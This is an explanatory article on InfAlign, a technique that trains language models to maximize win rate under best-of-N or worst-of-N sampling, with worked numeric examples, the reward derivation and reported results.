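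Ordinary alignment trains a model to win with a single answer, which is the wrong task if the developer plans to use best-of-N. Suppose model A always writes answers that beat 80% of the reference model's answers, while half of model B's answers beat 60% of the reference model's and the other half beat 95%. With one answer each, A has a win rate of 80% against the reference model and B has 77.5%. If every model instead returns the best of four answers, A's answer is still at the 80th percentile and beats all four of the reference model's answers only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). B has a 94% chance of writing at least one of its better answers, so its win rate is 77%.

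InfAlign trains for this second win rate, the one measured after best-of-N or any other known procedure. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best policy is still the solution to an ordinary RLHF problem, with a different reward:

$$\mathcal R(x,y)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\pi(y\mid x)}\,W(\pi\succ\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

Here *W* is the win rate after the procedure, so an answer's new reward is how much *W* would rise if the answer became slightly more likely. For best-of-4, an answer helps only if it is the best of eight, four from the model and four from the reference model. While the policy is still close to the reference, that happens with probability *u*⁷, where *u* is the fraction of the reference model's answers that the answer beats. An answer at the 90th percentile gets a reward of 0.48, and a median answer gets 0.008. Training for a single answer would use *u* itself, giving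 those answers rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Training on the new reward therefore favors a model that writes excellent answers some of the time, even if its others are mediocre.

For safety, the model's worst answer of N matters instead, because someone trying to extract harmful instructions can send the same request many times and needs only one bad reply. By the same reasoning with N = 4, the penalty for an answer is proportional to (1 − *u*)⁷, which is large only for the worst answers.

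The exact reward depends on the policy that training is meant to produce, so it is impractical to compute for a real language model. The practical version estimates *u* by sampling answers from the reference model, applies a fixed formula suited to the inference-time procedure, and then runs ordinary RLHF with the result as the reward. Balashankar and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries, using a judge separate from the reward model. Win rates after best-of-N or worst-of-N were 3 to 8% higher than with other leading alignment methods. With *u* itself as the reward, the method did about as well as those methods on single answers.

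InfAlign requires reinforcement learning and then N samples per request. The developer also has to choose the inference procedure before training. Model B in the example is better for best-of-4 but worse if the developer later switches to single answers to save money.
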